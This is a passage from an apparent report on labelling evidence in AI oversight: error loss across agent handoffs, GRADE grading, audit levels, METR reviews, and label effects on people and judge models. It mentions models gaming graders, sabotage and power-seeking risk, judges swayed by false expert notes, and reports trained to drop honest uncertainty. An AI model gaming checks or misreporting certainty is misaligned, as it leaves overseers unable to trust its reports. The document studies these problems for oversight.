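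Singh and Pawar planted 346 false numbers after the first stage. GPT-4o, judging the text without seeing the filings, detected 72.0% of them at that point but only 50.9% in the final report. Part of this drop may be harmless, because a judge cannot flag a number that is no longer in the text. In a second experiment, which used a different model for the agents, about 39% of the planted numbers had disappeared by the end even without any checks.

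The second experiment varied when a program checked the numbers against reference values, either once at the end or after each handoff.

| Checks | Planted errors still in the final report |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| One at the end | 58.4% |
| One after each handoff | 16.2% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. Their comparison exaggerates the effect of timing, because the check at the end could only detect errors, while the earlier ones also included an instruction for the next agent to correct them. If someone had corrected the final report, the middle figure would have been lower. The program also had the right answers to compare against, which an oversight pipeline rarely has.

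But the first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, while the last of the three caught only 10.7%. A program can easily check a number against its source, but it has little to check once a writer has turned that number into an explanation.

The program marked each wrong value with a note on what the next agent should use instead, but in 87 of 266 cases the agent removed the wrong value without adding the right one. Singh and Pawar suggest giving the agent the correct value directly instead of relying on it to follow the note.

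## Grading the strength of evidence, as medicine does

Even if a claim keeps its method label through every handoff, readers may still not know how far to trust it, because "model judgment" covers both excellent judges and nearly useless ones. Medicine had the same problem with types of study, and now grades the strength of evidence separately from the method that produced it.

### The limits of ranking study types

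In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment, so a later difference between the groups is probably due to the treatment. In an observational study, researchers compare people who happened to take a treatment with people who didn't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. For years, observational studies suggested that hormone therapy protected women from heart disease after menopause. In 2002, a large American trial, the Women's Health Initiative, found no such protection. One likely reason for the conflicting results is that the women who chose hormones were healthier to begin with.

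Guideline writers had been ranking evidence by study type since the late 1970s, with trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. With that ranking, they would have reached the right answer on hormones. But a trial can be weak evidence if it is tiny, loses track of half its patients, or measures blood pressure when patients care about strokes. And observational evidence is sometimes so overwhelming that no randomised trial is needed, as it was in showing that insulin keeps people with type 1 diabetes alive.

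An international working group developed GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) in the early 2000s. The system grades a whole body of evidence, meaning all the studies that bear on one question. Cochrane, a network that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, recommends GRADE for its own reviews.

### How GRADE reaches a grade

Reviewers grade each outcome separately, because the same trials may settle whether a drug relieves pain but reveal little about whether it prevents deaths. According to Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) in *From the Trenches*, evidence from randomised trials generally starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies at "low". Reviewers then look for five problems and can lower the grade by one or two levels for each.

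| Reason to lower the grade | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own pain |
| Inconsistency | Some trials found a large benefit and others found harm, with no clear reason |
| Indirectness | The trials tested adults, but the question is about children |
| Imprecision | The margin of error includes both a useful benefit and no benefit |
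| Publication bias | Researchers probably left trials with disappointing results unpublished |

Reviewers can also raise the grade, mainly for observational evidence. One reason is a very large effect, which differences between the groups are unlikely to explain fully. Another is a dose-response pattern, in which people who took more of the treatment benefited more. The third is that any remaining differences between the groups would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

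The result is a grade of high, moderate, low or very low. In *Italian Guidelines for the Management of Prolactinomas*, "high" means that further studies are unlikely to change confidence in the estimate, and "very low" means that the data are unreliable.

A summary-of-findings table has one row for each outcome. The row below, from a Cochrane review of compression stockings for airline passengers, is for clots in the veins just under the skin.

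| Risk without stockings | Risk with stockings | Relative risk | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 per 1,000 | 6 per 1,000 (2 to 15) | 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13) | 8 trials, 1,804 people | Moderate |

The second figure is the first multiplied by the relative risk (13 × 0.45 ≈ 6). The evidence started at "high" because it came from randomised trials. The reviewers lowered it one level for imprecision because the interval runs from an 82% reduction in risk to a 13% increase. The same review rates the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless deep-vein clots as "high" and the evidence that they reduce swelling as "low". Labelling all three rows "randomised trial" would not show these differences.

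According to *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews*, guideline panels use the grades for all the outcomes to decide what to recommend, in a process separate from the grading itself. A strong recommendation means that the panel is confident the benefits outweigh the harms, and that nearly all well-informed patients should follow it. A weak or conditional recommendation means that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, and that the right choice depends on what the patient values.

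### Whether reviewers agree

Hartling and colleagues had pairs of experienced reviewers independently grade the evidence in three systematic reviews. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, or as a percentage where kappa could not be calculated because one reviewer had given every item the same rating.

| | Bronchiolitis (51 assessments) | Torn shoulder tendons (24) | Pain after hip fracture (36) |
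|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 0.41 | 33% | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Directness | 41% | 100% | 100% |
| Precision | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overall grade | 0.44 | 58% | 0.18 |

These are poor results for people with years of training. Reviewers had trouble judging precision in every review, because doing so requires knowing how large an effect would matter to patients, and many fields of medicine have no accepted answer. The reviewers also disagreed about the lowest grades. Some gave "low" to any outcome with at least one study and "very low" only to outcomes with none.

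Reviewers on other teams have agreed more closely. In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, the average kappa was 0.75, with a range of 0.5 to 1.0 across pairs of reviewers. In *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain*, kappa was 0.85. That team set the grade by counting how many of the five problems were serious, which leaves less room for disagreement. A counting rule makes grades more repeatable but not necessarily more accurate, just as a deterministic check can be repeatable but wrong if its condition is poorly chosen.

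Hartling and colleagues objected that GRADE's starting levels treated all observational studies as one group, although a study that follows patients forward in time and adjusts for their differences is less prone to bias than one that looks back through old records without adjusting. GRADE's developers later changed the levels, and since 2019 reviewers have been able to start observational evidence at "high" if they assess it with ROBINS-I, a tool that compares each study with an ideal trial. Most of that evidence still ends up at "low", but now because reviewers find specific problems in it. In 2025, GRADE's developers published Core GRADE, a shorter version for people who found the full guidance too complicated.

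If a high grade means that later studies are unlikely to change an estimate, grades should predict which estimates stay stable as new studies come in. Gartlehner and colleagues tested this in 2016 and found that grades predicted stability poorly. A grade is therefore better read as a structured list of known weaknesses than as a forecast.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

In 2014, Alexander and colleagues found that more than half of the strong recommendations in a set of World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of this is probably a failure of the system, but GRADE allows strong recommendations based on such evidence in certain situations. *Metformin in the management of antipsychotic-induced weight gain in adults with psychosis*, a guideline that contains several of these recommendations, gives two examples: a potentially serious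 threat to health, and a choice between similar options where one is clearly less risky or costly.

*Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* collects other reasons from WHO guidelines for making strong recommendations on thin evidence. For example, WHO recommends investing in rural infrastructure so that health workers have decent living conditions, because the people concerned badly need it and it has no known harm. Panels don't always make strong recommendations in such cases. In its 2020 update on drug-resistant tuberculosis, WHO made two new recommendations on very low certainty evidence, both conditional.

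AI developers face similar choices. Weak evidence that a model cheats on its training tasks may justify repairing the tasks, because the repair takes little effort and does little damage if it turns out to be unnecessary. Equally weak evidence that a model is safe doesn't justify releasing it. If a report gives only the decision, readers can't tell whether the developer found strong evidence or acted on weak evidence out of caution. Reports should therefore state the decision and the certainty grade behind it separately.

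### What this means for method labels

Like the study type in GRADE, a method label provides a sensible starting level, but someone then has to examine the particular evidence. A good observational study can be more reliable than a poor randomised trial, and a careful judge model can likewise be more reliable than a hurried reviewer.

The grade can't replace the label, either. *Guidelines development protocol and findings*, part of Australia's guidelines on diabetic foot disease, says that "low" typically describes either seriously flawed trials or observational studies that agree with each other. Someone who wants better evidence needs to know which, to decide whether to run a better trial or a first one.

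Choosing a starting level for evidence is harder in AI oversight than in medicine. Medicine can reasonably start randomised trials higher because randomisation removes a known source of error. There is no comparable reason to start human review above model judgment in general, since the better judge depends on the task. It would be more defensible to start a verdict higher if somebody had measured the error rates of the person or model that gave it.

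The starting level can also depend on the type of claim. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues, 2026) adapts GRADE to a review of 2,289 studies on how AI systems decide which model or component should handle a task. Descriptive findings, such as how common a design is, start at "high". Claims that one approach performs better than another start at "low", because each study picked its own baselines. All of these comparative claims ended at "low" or "very low". Those grades are probably fair, but they vary too little to help much in choosing between approaches.

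Grades are also harder to pass along a pipeline than method labels, because a program can combine the labels but somebody has to grade each important conclusion afresh. *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, an overview of earlier reviews, did not reuse the GRADE ratings those reviews had published, because some reviewers may have been stricter than others. Instead, two people graded everything again by the same criteria. Old evidence may also be used to answer a new question. A judge's verdicts on coding transcripts might be strong evidence about coding but only indirect evidence about how the model behaves in conversation.

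### An illustration with one oversight claim

The example below and its starting levels are invented, and nobody has tested the levels. The example reuses the judge model from the earlier worked example, which flagged 120 of 10,000 transcripts. The claim, corrected for the judge's errors, is that the model being judged gamed its grader in about 0.25% of episodes.

The first step is to read the method label, "model judgment". Suppose such claims start at "moderate" if people have measured the judge's error rates and at "low" if they haven't. The second step is to look for the five problems.

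| Question | Finding | Grade so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | People measured the judge's error rates | Moderate |
| Risk of bias | They labelled the test cases without seeing its verdicts | Moderate |
| Inconsistency | Three runs of the judge gave similar rates | Moderate |
| Indirectness | The test cases came from the previous model | Low |
| Imprecision | The true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 1% | Very low |
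| Selective reporting | The developer fixed the prompt and cut-off in advance | Very low |

Selective reporting is the counterpart of publication bias in medicine. A developer who tries ten prompts and reports only the one with the lowest rate is doing much the same thing as a company that publishes only its successful trials.

Suppose people then read the 120 flagged transcripts and confirm 20 cases. The claim that the model sometimes games its grader now has the label "human review" and could reasonably get a "high" grade, but the claim about how often it does so stays at "very low".

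A very large effect could raise the grade here too, because judge errors that overwhelm a rate of 0.25% make little difference to a much higher one. If the judge had flagged 40% of the transcripts, the corrected rate would be 49%, and it would still be 47% if the judge's specificity on the new model were 0.95 instead of 0.99.

### AI Assurance Levels

AI assessors have begun to build scales of their own. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company can provide. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them, and examine the company as a whole, whereas their conclusions at lower levels are mostly limited to a particular system.

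| Level | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | The near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible; auditors could rule out significant deception by the company |

An AAL describes a whole audit, but the claims within that audit can rest on different kinds of evidence. Auditors might confirm from computer logs that a safeguard was running but take the company's word for how it was tuned. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise or analyse material too sensitive to show to auditors directly. Even an audit with deep access could therefore contain findings that rest on a model's judgment, so each claim would need a label stating the method behind it, in addition to the audit's overall level.

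They also want each finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one stops being true. A pipeline that records the claims behind each conclusion could identify the lapsed findings with the same search that finds conclusions affected by a faulty judge.

### Five tiers for self-improvement research

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) graded research on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system proposes changes to itself and keeps those that seem to work. They searched for papers up to 17 October and found 90 studies that tested such a system and described it in those terms.

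| Tier | What the study reports | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A demonstration, without measuring the effect of the changes | 2 |
| E1 | A gain measured only on the tasks used during development | 7 |
| E2 | A test of the final system on tasks at least partly kept apart from development | 36 |
| E3 | E2, plus such tests of intermediate versions or of repeated runs | 32 |
| E4 | E3, plus a comparison, at equal cost, that bears on whether the system got better at improving itself | 13 |

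The tiers depend only on which tests a study reports, not on the results, so they resemble medicine's old rankings of study types. They share the weakness that a study can rank highly without running the test its claim needs. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better method of improvement, 11 reached the top tier, but only four of the 26 had run the comparison that isolates such a gain, which applies an earlier and a later version of the method to identical starting systems on the same budget. One of the four found that the original method added 4.9 points and the updated one 7.2. The researchers therefore base their main findings on the evidence each claim needs and use the tiers only as a summary.

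An AI assistant did most of the grading. It read every paper and proposed the codes that the tiers are based on. A person then coded a random sample of 30 papers without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answer came from whom, and sided with the person in 174.

The assistant's mistakes often favoured the studies. Of the 29 sampled papers that stayed in the analysis, it recorded 66% as testing on tasks that had played no part in selecting changes, but the settled figure was 41%. It recorded 17% as describing their results more broadly than their tests allowed, while the settled figure was 55%. The share in the top tier changed much less, from 10% to 14%. The researchers revised their rules and recoded all the papers, again with AI assistance. No person reviewed the codes of the unsampled papers one by one, apart from a separate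 human check of the comparisons between improvement methods. The counts in the table are therefore mostly model judgments, and the human-checked sample shows where they are likely to be wrong.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) proposes a similar scale, from L0 to L3, for systems such as robots. It records the amount of human involvement and the independence of the evaluator separately from the level. An oversight claim likewise needs one field for the strength of the evidence and others for how that evidence arose.

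### How METR marks private evidence

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, listed public and non-public evidence under separate headings and tried to mark each place where private material had shaped its opinion. It tagged some objections "Issue resolved by private correspondence", meaning it dropped them after Anthropic supplied information missing from the report.

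In one case, METR had a significant concern about whether Anthropic's training tasks rewarded models for seeking power. After Anthropic privately described the results of its automated scans and a human review, METR reduced the concern to a minor one. METR also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic had told it privately as well. Readers learn that the rating changed and why, and that they could not have reached the new rating from the public report.

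METR rates each major claim on whether the company explains its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees. A claim can rate well on one of these measures and poorly on another. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but thought that Anthropic's report did not establish the claim. It was persuaded instead by its own tests and by months of public use without credible reports of the model substantially automating a dangerous field of research.

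Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked how likely the model was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", which covers everything from impossible to nearly even odds. Anthropic followed up only with the five people who at first gave a different answer, then reported that no participant thought the model met the threshold. METR pointed out in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The survey would be labeled "human review", and under GRADE's approach it would lose levels for bias, imprecision and probably indirectness.

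Some evidence will stay private because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, as Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is therefore giving METR access similar to an employee's and having METR publish its conclusions. The terms of each review affect what readers can infer from those conclusions. Anthropic could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. For two assessments in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing information.

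METR used that right in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In the accompanying *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

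These marks let readers run a version of the removal test, removing private evidence instead of a model's verdicts. METR's March conclusion mostly holds, because METR says the redacted passages had little influence on it. The November conclusions lose most of their best support, so a reader who accepts them is largely trusting METR. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, objects to relying on such trust. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgment, and that companies do not yet make the structured, standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify or refute.

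## How labels change what readers and models believe

Readers may disregard a label even when it is correct and reaches them intact, as some guideline panels do with a low certainty grade. A label can also change what people believe about unlabeled claims. No published experiment seems to have tested method labels on oversight reports. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on fact-checkers' tags, notices that a text or image is AI-generated, and notes to a judge model about the source of a text or verdict.

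### The implied truth effect

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false news stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) examined how such tags affect the way readers see stories without them.

Suppose a reader thinks that half of 100 headlines are false, and that fact-checkers examine 50 of them and tag the 25 they find to be false. Of the 75 untagged headlines, 50 are true, so the reader should now give each one a 67% chance of being true, up from 50%. This inference is sound, but it also makes the 25 false headlines that nobody examined more believable. If the checkers also tag true headlines, a missing tag means only that nobody has checked the headline, and its chance of being true goes back to 50%.

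In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags, and the other saw the "disputed" tag on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tag lowered a false headline's average rating from 0.220 to 0.187. In the group that saw tags, the average for untagged false headlines was higher, at 0.229. Both effects are small, especially the second.

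The second experiment used a much more visible stamp and asked 1,568 social media users which headlines they would consider sharing. It also added a third group, who saw "TRUE" stamps as well as "FALSE" ones. "FALSE" stamps appeared on three-quarters of the false headlines, and "TRUE" stamps on three-quarters of the true ones.

| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
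| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, people became more willing to share false headlines that had no stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. The increase from having no stamp (middle column) was statistically indistinguishable from the increase from a "TRUE" stamp (last column). An oversight report that marks only its model judgments could therefore lead readers to trust its unmarked claims about as much as if it had labeled them verified.

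Tagging only some false headlines can do more harm than good. Based on the first experiment's figures, tags lower average belief in false headlines only if at least about a quarter of them are tagged. Based on the second experiment's figures, tags reduce sharing only if at least about a third are tagged. Both calculations assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size when tags are rarer. That is doubtful, because readers who know that tags are rare should infer less from a missing one.

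Later results mostly agree. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and labelled three of those six. The labels reduced belief that the pictured events were real by about 0.27 standard deviations, and belief in unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found, in two experiments with 11,044 people, that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. But in a headline experiment published in 2019, Clayton and colleagues found that "Disputed" and "Rated false" tags did not change belief in untagged headlines. The effect on unlabelled content is probably real but small, and it may not appear in every setting.

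### What readers make of an "AI" label

The "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps helped people distinguish true headlines from false ones when deciding what to pass on. Without stamps, the percentage of true headlines people would pass on was 11 points higher than the percentage of false ones. With both stamps in use, the gap was about 26 points, averaged over stamped and unstamped headlines. But those stamps gave readers the answer, whereas a method label describes only how somebody reached it. A method label is therefore closer to what *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) calls a process-based label, which describes how content was produced rather than whether it might mislead.

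Process labels tend to lower belief in true and false content alike. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that AI labels made a representative sample of UK adults rate content as less accurate, but had limited other effects. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that American readers doubted labeled headlines even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. Readers might likewise assume that a conclusion labeled "model judgment" involved no human work, even where a person wrote the judge's instructions and checked a sample of its verdicts.

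In some experiments, AI labels made readers worse at telling true claims from false ones. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), as summarised by the German research centre CISPA, found that readers relied heavily on whether a post had an AI label. They became more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled images and more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. The Debrief reports an experiment with more than 400 participants in which disclosing that AI wrote a science post could make misinformation more credible and lower trust in correct information.

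Other labels had little or no effect on what people concluded. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policy. The messages moved their views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the writer, and most participants believed the label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 UK adults one news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI image. Those who thought the picture was AI-generated rated the outlet about 10 points lower, even when the photograph was real. Labels did little to correct their mistakes.

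These readers were judging news and politics, often in a few seconds. Auditors may behave differently because they have a professional reason to care about method. Still, the results suggest that a "model judgment" tag with no further detail would make readers somewhat more suspicious of every tagged claim, regardless of how good the model's judgment was.

More specific information seems to work better. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites work in three domains in which telling people where an AI system tends to fail helped them catch its errors and rely on it appropriately. It also cites a study in which matching a model's explanations to its internal confidence narrowed the gap between how sure users were and how often the model was right. In another study, ordinary explanations increased reliance on wrong answers. This favours adding the judge's known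 weaknesses to a method label ("often misses sabotage in long transcripts") over adding a general word such as "uncertain".

### Whether judge models favour a source

Models also read labels, because many pipelines pass one model's findings to another. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and asked which text in each pair was better and why. A sentence after each pair attributed each text to a human author, a human expert, a language model or an unknown source. The researchers then swapped the two attributions and asked again, so a model that ignored the attributions would make the same choice both times.

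GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when the labels credited it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, and 44% of the time with the labels swapped. Averaged over both arrangements, the "expert" answer won 59% of the comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the label had no effect. Answers credited to humans beat those credited to language models, which in turn beat those credited to unknown sources, though some of these gaps are only three or four pairs in a hundred and could be chance. Neither judge mentioned the attribution in any explanation, and both cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

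*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested six models and found much larger effects in some. When Gemma 3 judged stories, swapping the "human" and "language model" labels moved its choices by 45 points, so the story labelled human won 72.5% of the time. Explanations mentioned the source in at most 2% of cases. Models mentioned other labels more often but were no less influenced by them. Qwen3 referred to the author's level of education in 76% of its explanations of factual answers, but that label still shifted its verdicts considerably.

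Not every test finds a large bias. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how far models agreed with statements, and attributing a statement to a person or to a language model changed the scores by less than 1%. The task may partly explain why other tests find a larger effect. A slight preference can decide a choice between two similar texts but barely changes a score on a scale.

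All of these judges saw only text. The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* could also run code, query databases and open files, but a false note still swayed them. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict on whether an AI agent had completed its task, then added a note in which a domain expert stated the opposite. The next table covers the verdicts that were correct before the researchers added the note.

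| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts the note overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) |

The most accurate judge was the easiest to sway. In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had correctly moved all 200 customer records into a database, but still failed the agent and wrote, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." A judge's explanation sometimes mentions a label's influence, but not always, so a developer has to test for it by changing the label and rerunning the judge.

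In a separate test, *Grounded but Not Immune* varied the claim's supposed source. Sonnet 4.6 read transcripts of failed tasks with a note that listed every type of error on a checklist as present. The figures cover only the errors it had not reported without the note, and show the share it reported with the note.

| Who had supposedly flagged the errors | Share of the remaining errors then reported |
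|---|---|
| Domain expert | 79.8% |
| Reviewer | 68.5% |
| Nobody named | 61.9% |
| Automated checker | 53.5% |
| Earlier judge model | 38.1% |

This is close to an experiment on method labels. The judge gave the most weight to people, less to code and the least to another model, a ranking that the evidence on accuracy doesn't support. A claim with no source influenced the judge more than one from an automated checker. The wording varied slightly between rows, and there was no answer key for individual errors, so some of the added errors may have been real. The confidence of the wording also mattered. With the automated checker as the source, "definitely" produced 62.4% and "possibly" 21.9%.

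Deferring to experts can be the right choice. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the note always contradicted the judge, but a real expert would often agree with the judge and would usually be worth listening to when they disagreed. The danger is that an expert's label can add weight to a weak or false claim. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that attributing an answer to human experts strengthened its influence whether it was right or wrong.

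### Cheap ways to get a better label

If "human review" brings less scrutiny than "model judgment", everyone who produces claims has a reason to do the least work that earns the less scrutinized label. A developer can have someone approve 500 verdicts in an afternoon and accurately label them "human review". An engineer can add a test that almost nothing fails and accurately call the result a deterministic check.

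One well-documented case of hurried sign-off comes from mortgage lending. In many US states, courts let lenders repossess a home based on a sworn statement by an employee with personal knowledge of the loan. In 2010, it emerged that courts had been relying on statements that an employee of the lender GMAC signed without checking what they said, at a rate of about 10,000 a month, or roughly one a minute.

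Car makers have done something similar with an automated test. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and switched on the full pollution controls only during the tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory readings were accurate and reproducible, but they were a poor guide to emissions in ordinary driving.

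Training can give a model the same incentive, and signs of good sourcing are especially easy for it to add. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that judge models openly favoured answers with citations, even fake ones. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), GPT-5.5 preferred complete answers with citations in 98% of comparisons, against 67% for complete answers without them. A revised judging procedure brought both to about 83%, so developers can reduce this bias. Models may also lose points for expressing honest doubt. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites research in which judge models marked down expressions of uncertainty and people did not. Training a report-writing model against such a judge could teach it to drop the word "unverified".

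Leaving off a label can also make a claim more trusted. In the table above, the judge trusted an unattributed claim far more than one attributed to an earlier judge model. A pipeline that allows blank labels therefore creates an incentive to leave them blank.

### Labelling everything, and hiding labels from judges

Labeling every claim, with "method unknown" as one of the options, fixes the problem of blank labels. The evidence comes from the third group in the experiment by Pennycook and colleagues, where adding "TRUE" stamps ended the advantage of unstamped false headlines. The stamps also made people less willing to share unstamped true headlines. In an oversight report, that side effect is acceptable and perhaps useful, since readers ought to be suspicious of claims of unknown origin.

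Judges that should decide on content, however, do better without the labels. Telling a judge to ignore the labels only partly substitutes for removing them. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, the note overturned 18% of Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts, but only 5% with a one-line instruction to disregard earlier verdicts. (The 18% gives more weight to the smaller datasets than the 11% above does.) But the instruction also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

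A pipeline can keep much of that benefit by withholding the earlier verdict until the judge has decided. Software removes the label and the earlier verdict from what the judge sees, then compares the two verdicts and sends disagreements to a person. Tapwal and colleagues tested a related method on judges comparing summaries. The judge first writes notes on each summary, with quotations from the source, and can't edit them afterwards. It then scores the summaries from the notes alone. Tapwal and colleagues report that this made judges markedly less sensitive to true, false and meaningless labels than ordinary prompting did.

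The software should remove the label but keep the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge checking answers for errors found 61% of the errors without the source document and 92% with it. When given an unrelated document instead, it found 76%, but its false alarms on error-free answers rose by 69%.

### Showing the few claims that matter

Readers of a safety report need the labels, but not all at once. A report with 20 conclusions could rest on hundreds of labelled claims, and most readers would skip labels that appeared on every line. The removal test can identify the claims a conclusion would fail without, so the report can show those and link to the rest. This invented example shows what a reader might see.

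| | |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The agent deleted a file without being asked |
| Does it stand without model judgments? | No |
| What it depends on | One judge model's verdict that the user had made no such request |
| The judge's record | Flagged 40 of 50 known cases and 10 of 1,000 harmless ones |
| Known weakness | Misses requests made early in long conversations |
| Evidence | Link to the user's messages |

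No experiment has compared this display with a fully tagged report, so the support for it is indirect. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* found that people's scrutiny of AI answers improves most reliably with features that make checking easier. A link to a few messages is much easier to check than a list of 300 sources.

People don't always check carefully, even when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool while getting information from a chatbot, but over-reliance persisted, and some checked the chatbot's answers by asking the same chatbot. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which are diagrams of linked facts, over-trusted wrong answers that came with helpful-looking pictures of the evidence. Model-written explanations are riskier still. *To Believe or Not To Believe*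 (2026) cites an experiment in which they made people more likely to accept false claims. The last row of the display should therefore open the original messages, not a model's summary.

The timing of a label may also matter. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* compared "true" and "false" tags shown before, during or after people read a headline. A week later, people who had seen the tags after reading were best at telling true headlines from false ones. Delaying the label also helps reviewers avoid automation bias.

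### Auditing labels at random

None of these displays stops people from obtaining a label with little effort. To prevent that, someone has to sample labels at random and find out whether the reviewer opened the transcript, whether a blind second reviewer agrees, and whether the deterministic check can fail on a bad input.

Auditors can detect widespread false "human review" labels by checking a modest sample. If one label in ten is attached to work that nobody properly reviewed, 50 random checks will find at least one such label 99.5% of the time. Discouraging the practice also requires a penalty. If skipping a proper review saves ten minutes and auditors check one label in 20, the penalty for being caught has to be worse for the reviewer than losing 200 minutes.

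*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested this approach on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 industrial plants. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors for accuracy.

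Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. Because the researchers changed several rules together, the experiment can't show how much the repeat measurements would have achieved alone. Most AI developers still choose and pay the people who review their models, so random checks of their labels may accomplish less unless someone else pays the checkers.

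## Labels in debate and other methods for supervising more capable AI

Random checks of labels work only if the checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Nobody could do that for a proof thousands of pages long, or for every decision an AI system made during a month of research. Several designs for scalable oversight therefore have a person check one small piece of the work and rely on a procedure to expose errors in the rest. An answer produced this way rests on models, a person and the procedure, and none of the three method labels describes that combination.

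### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems by having them argue. Two debaters answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person decides which debater said the most true and useful things, and training rewards the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

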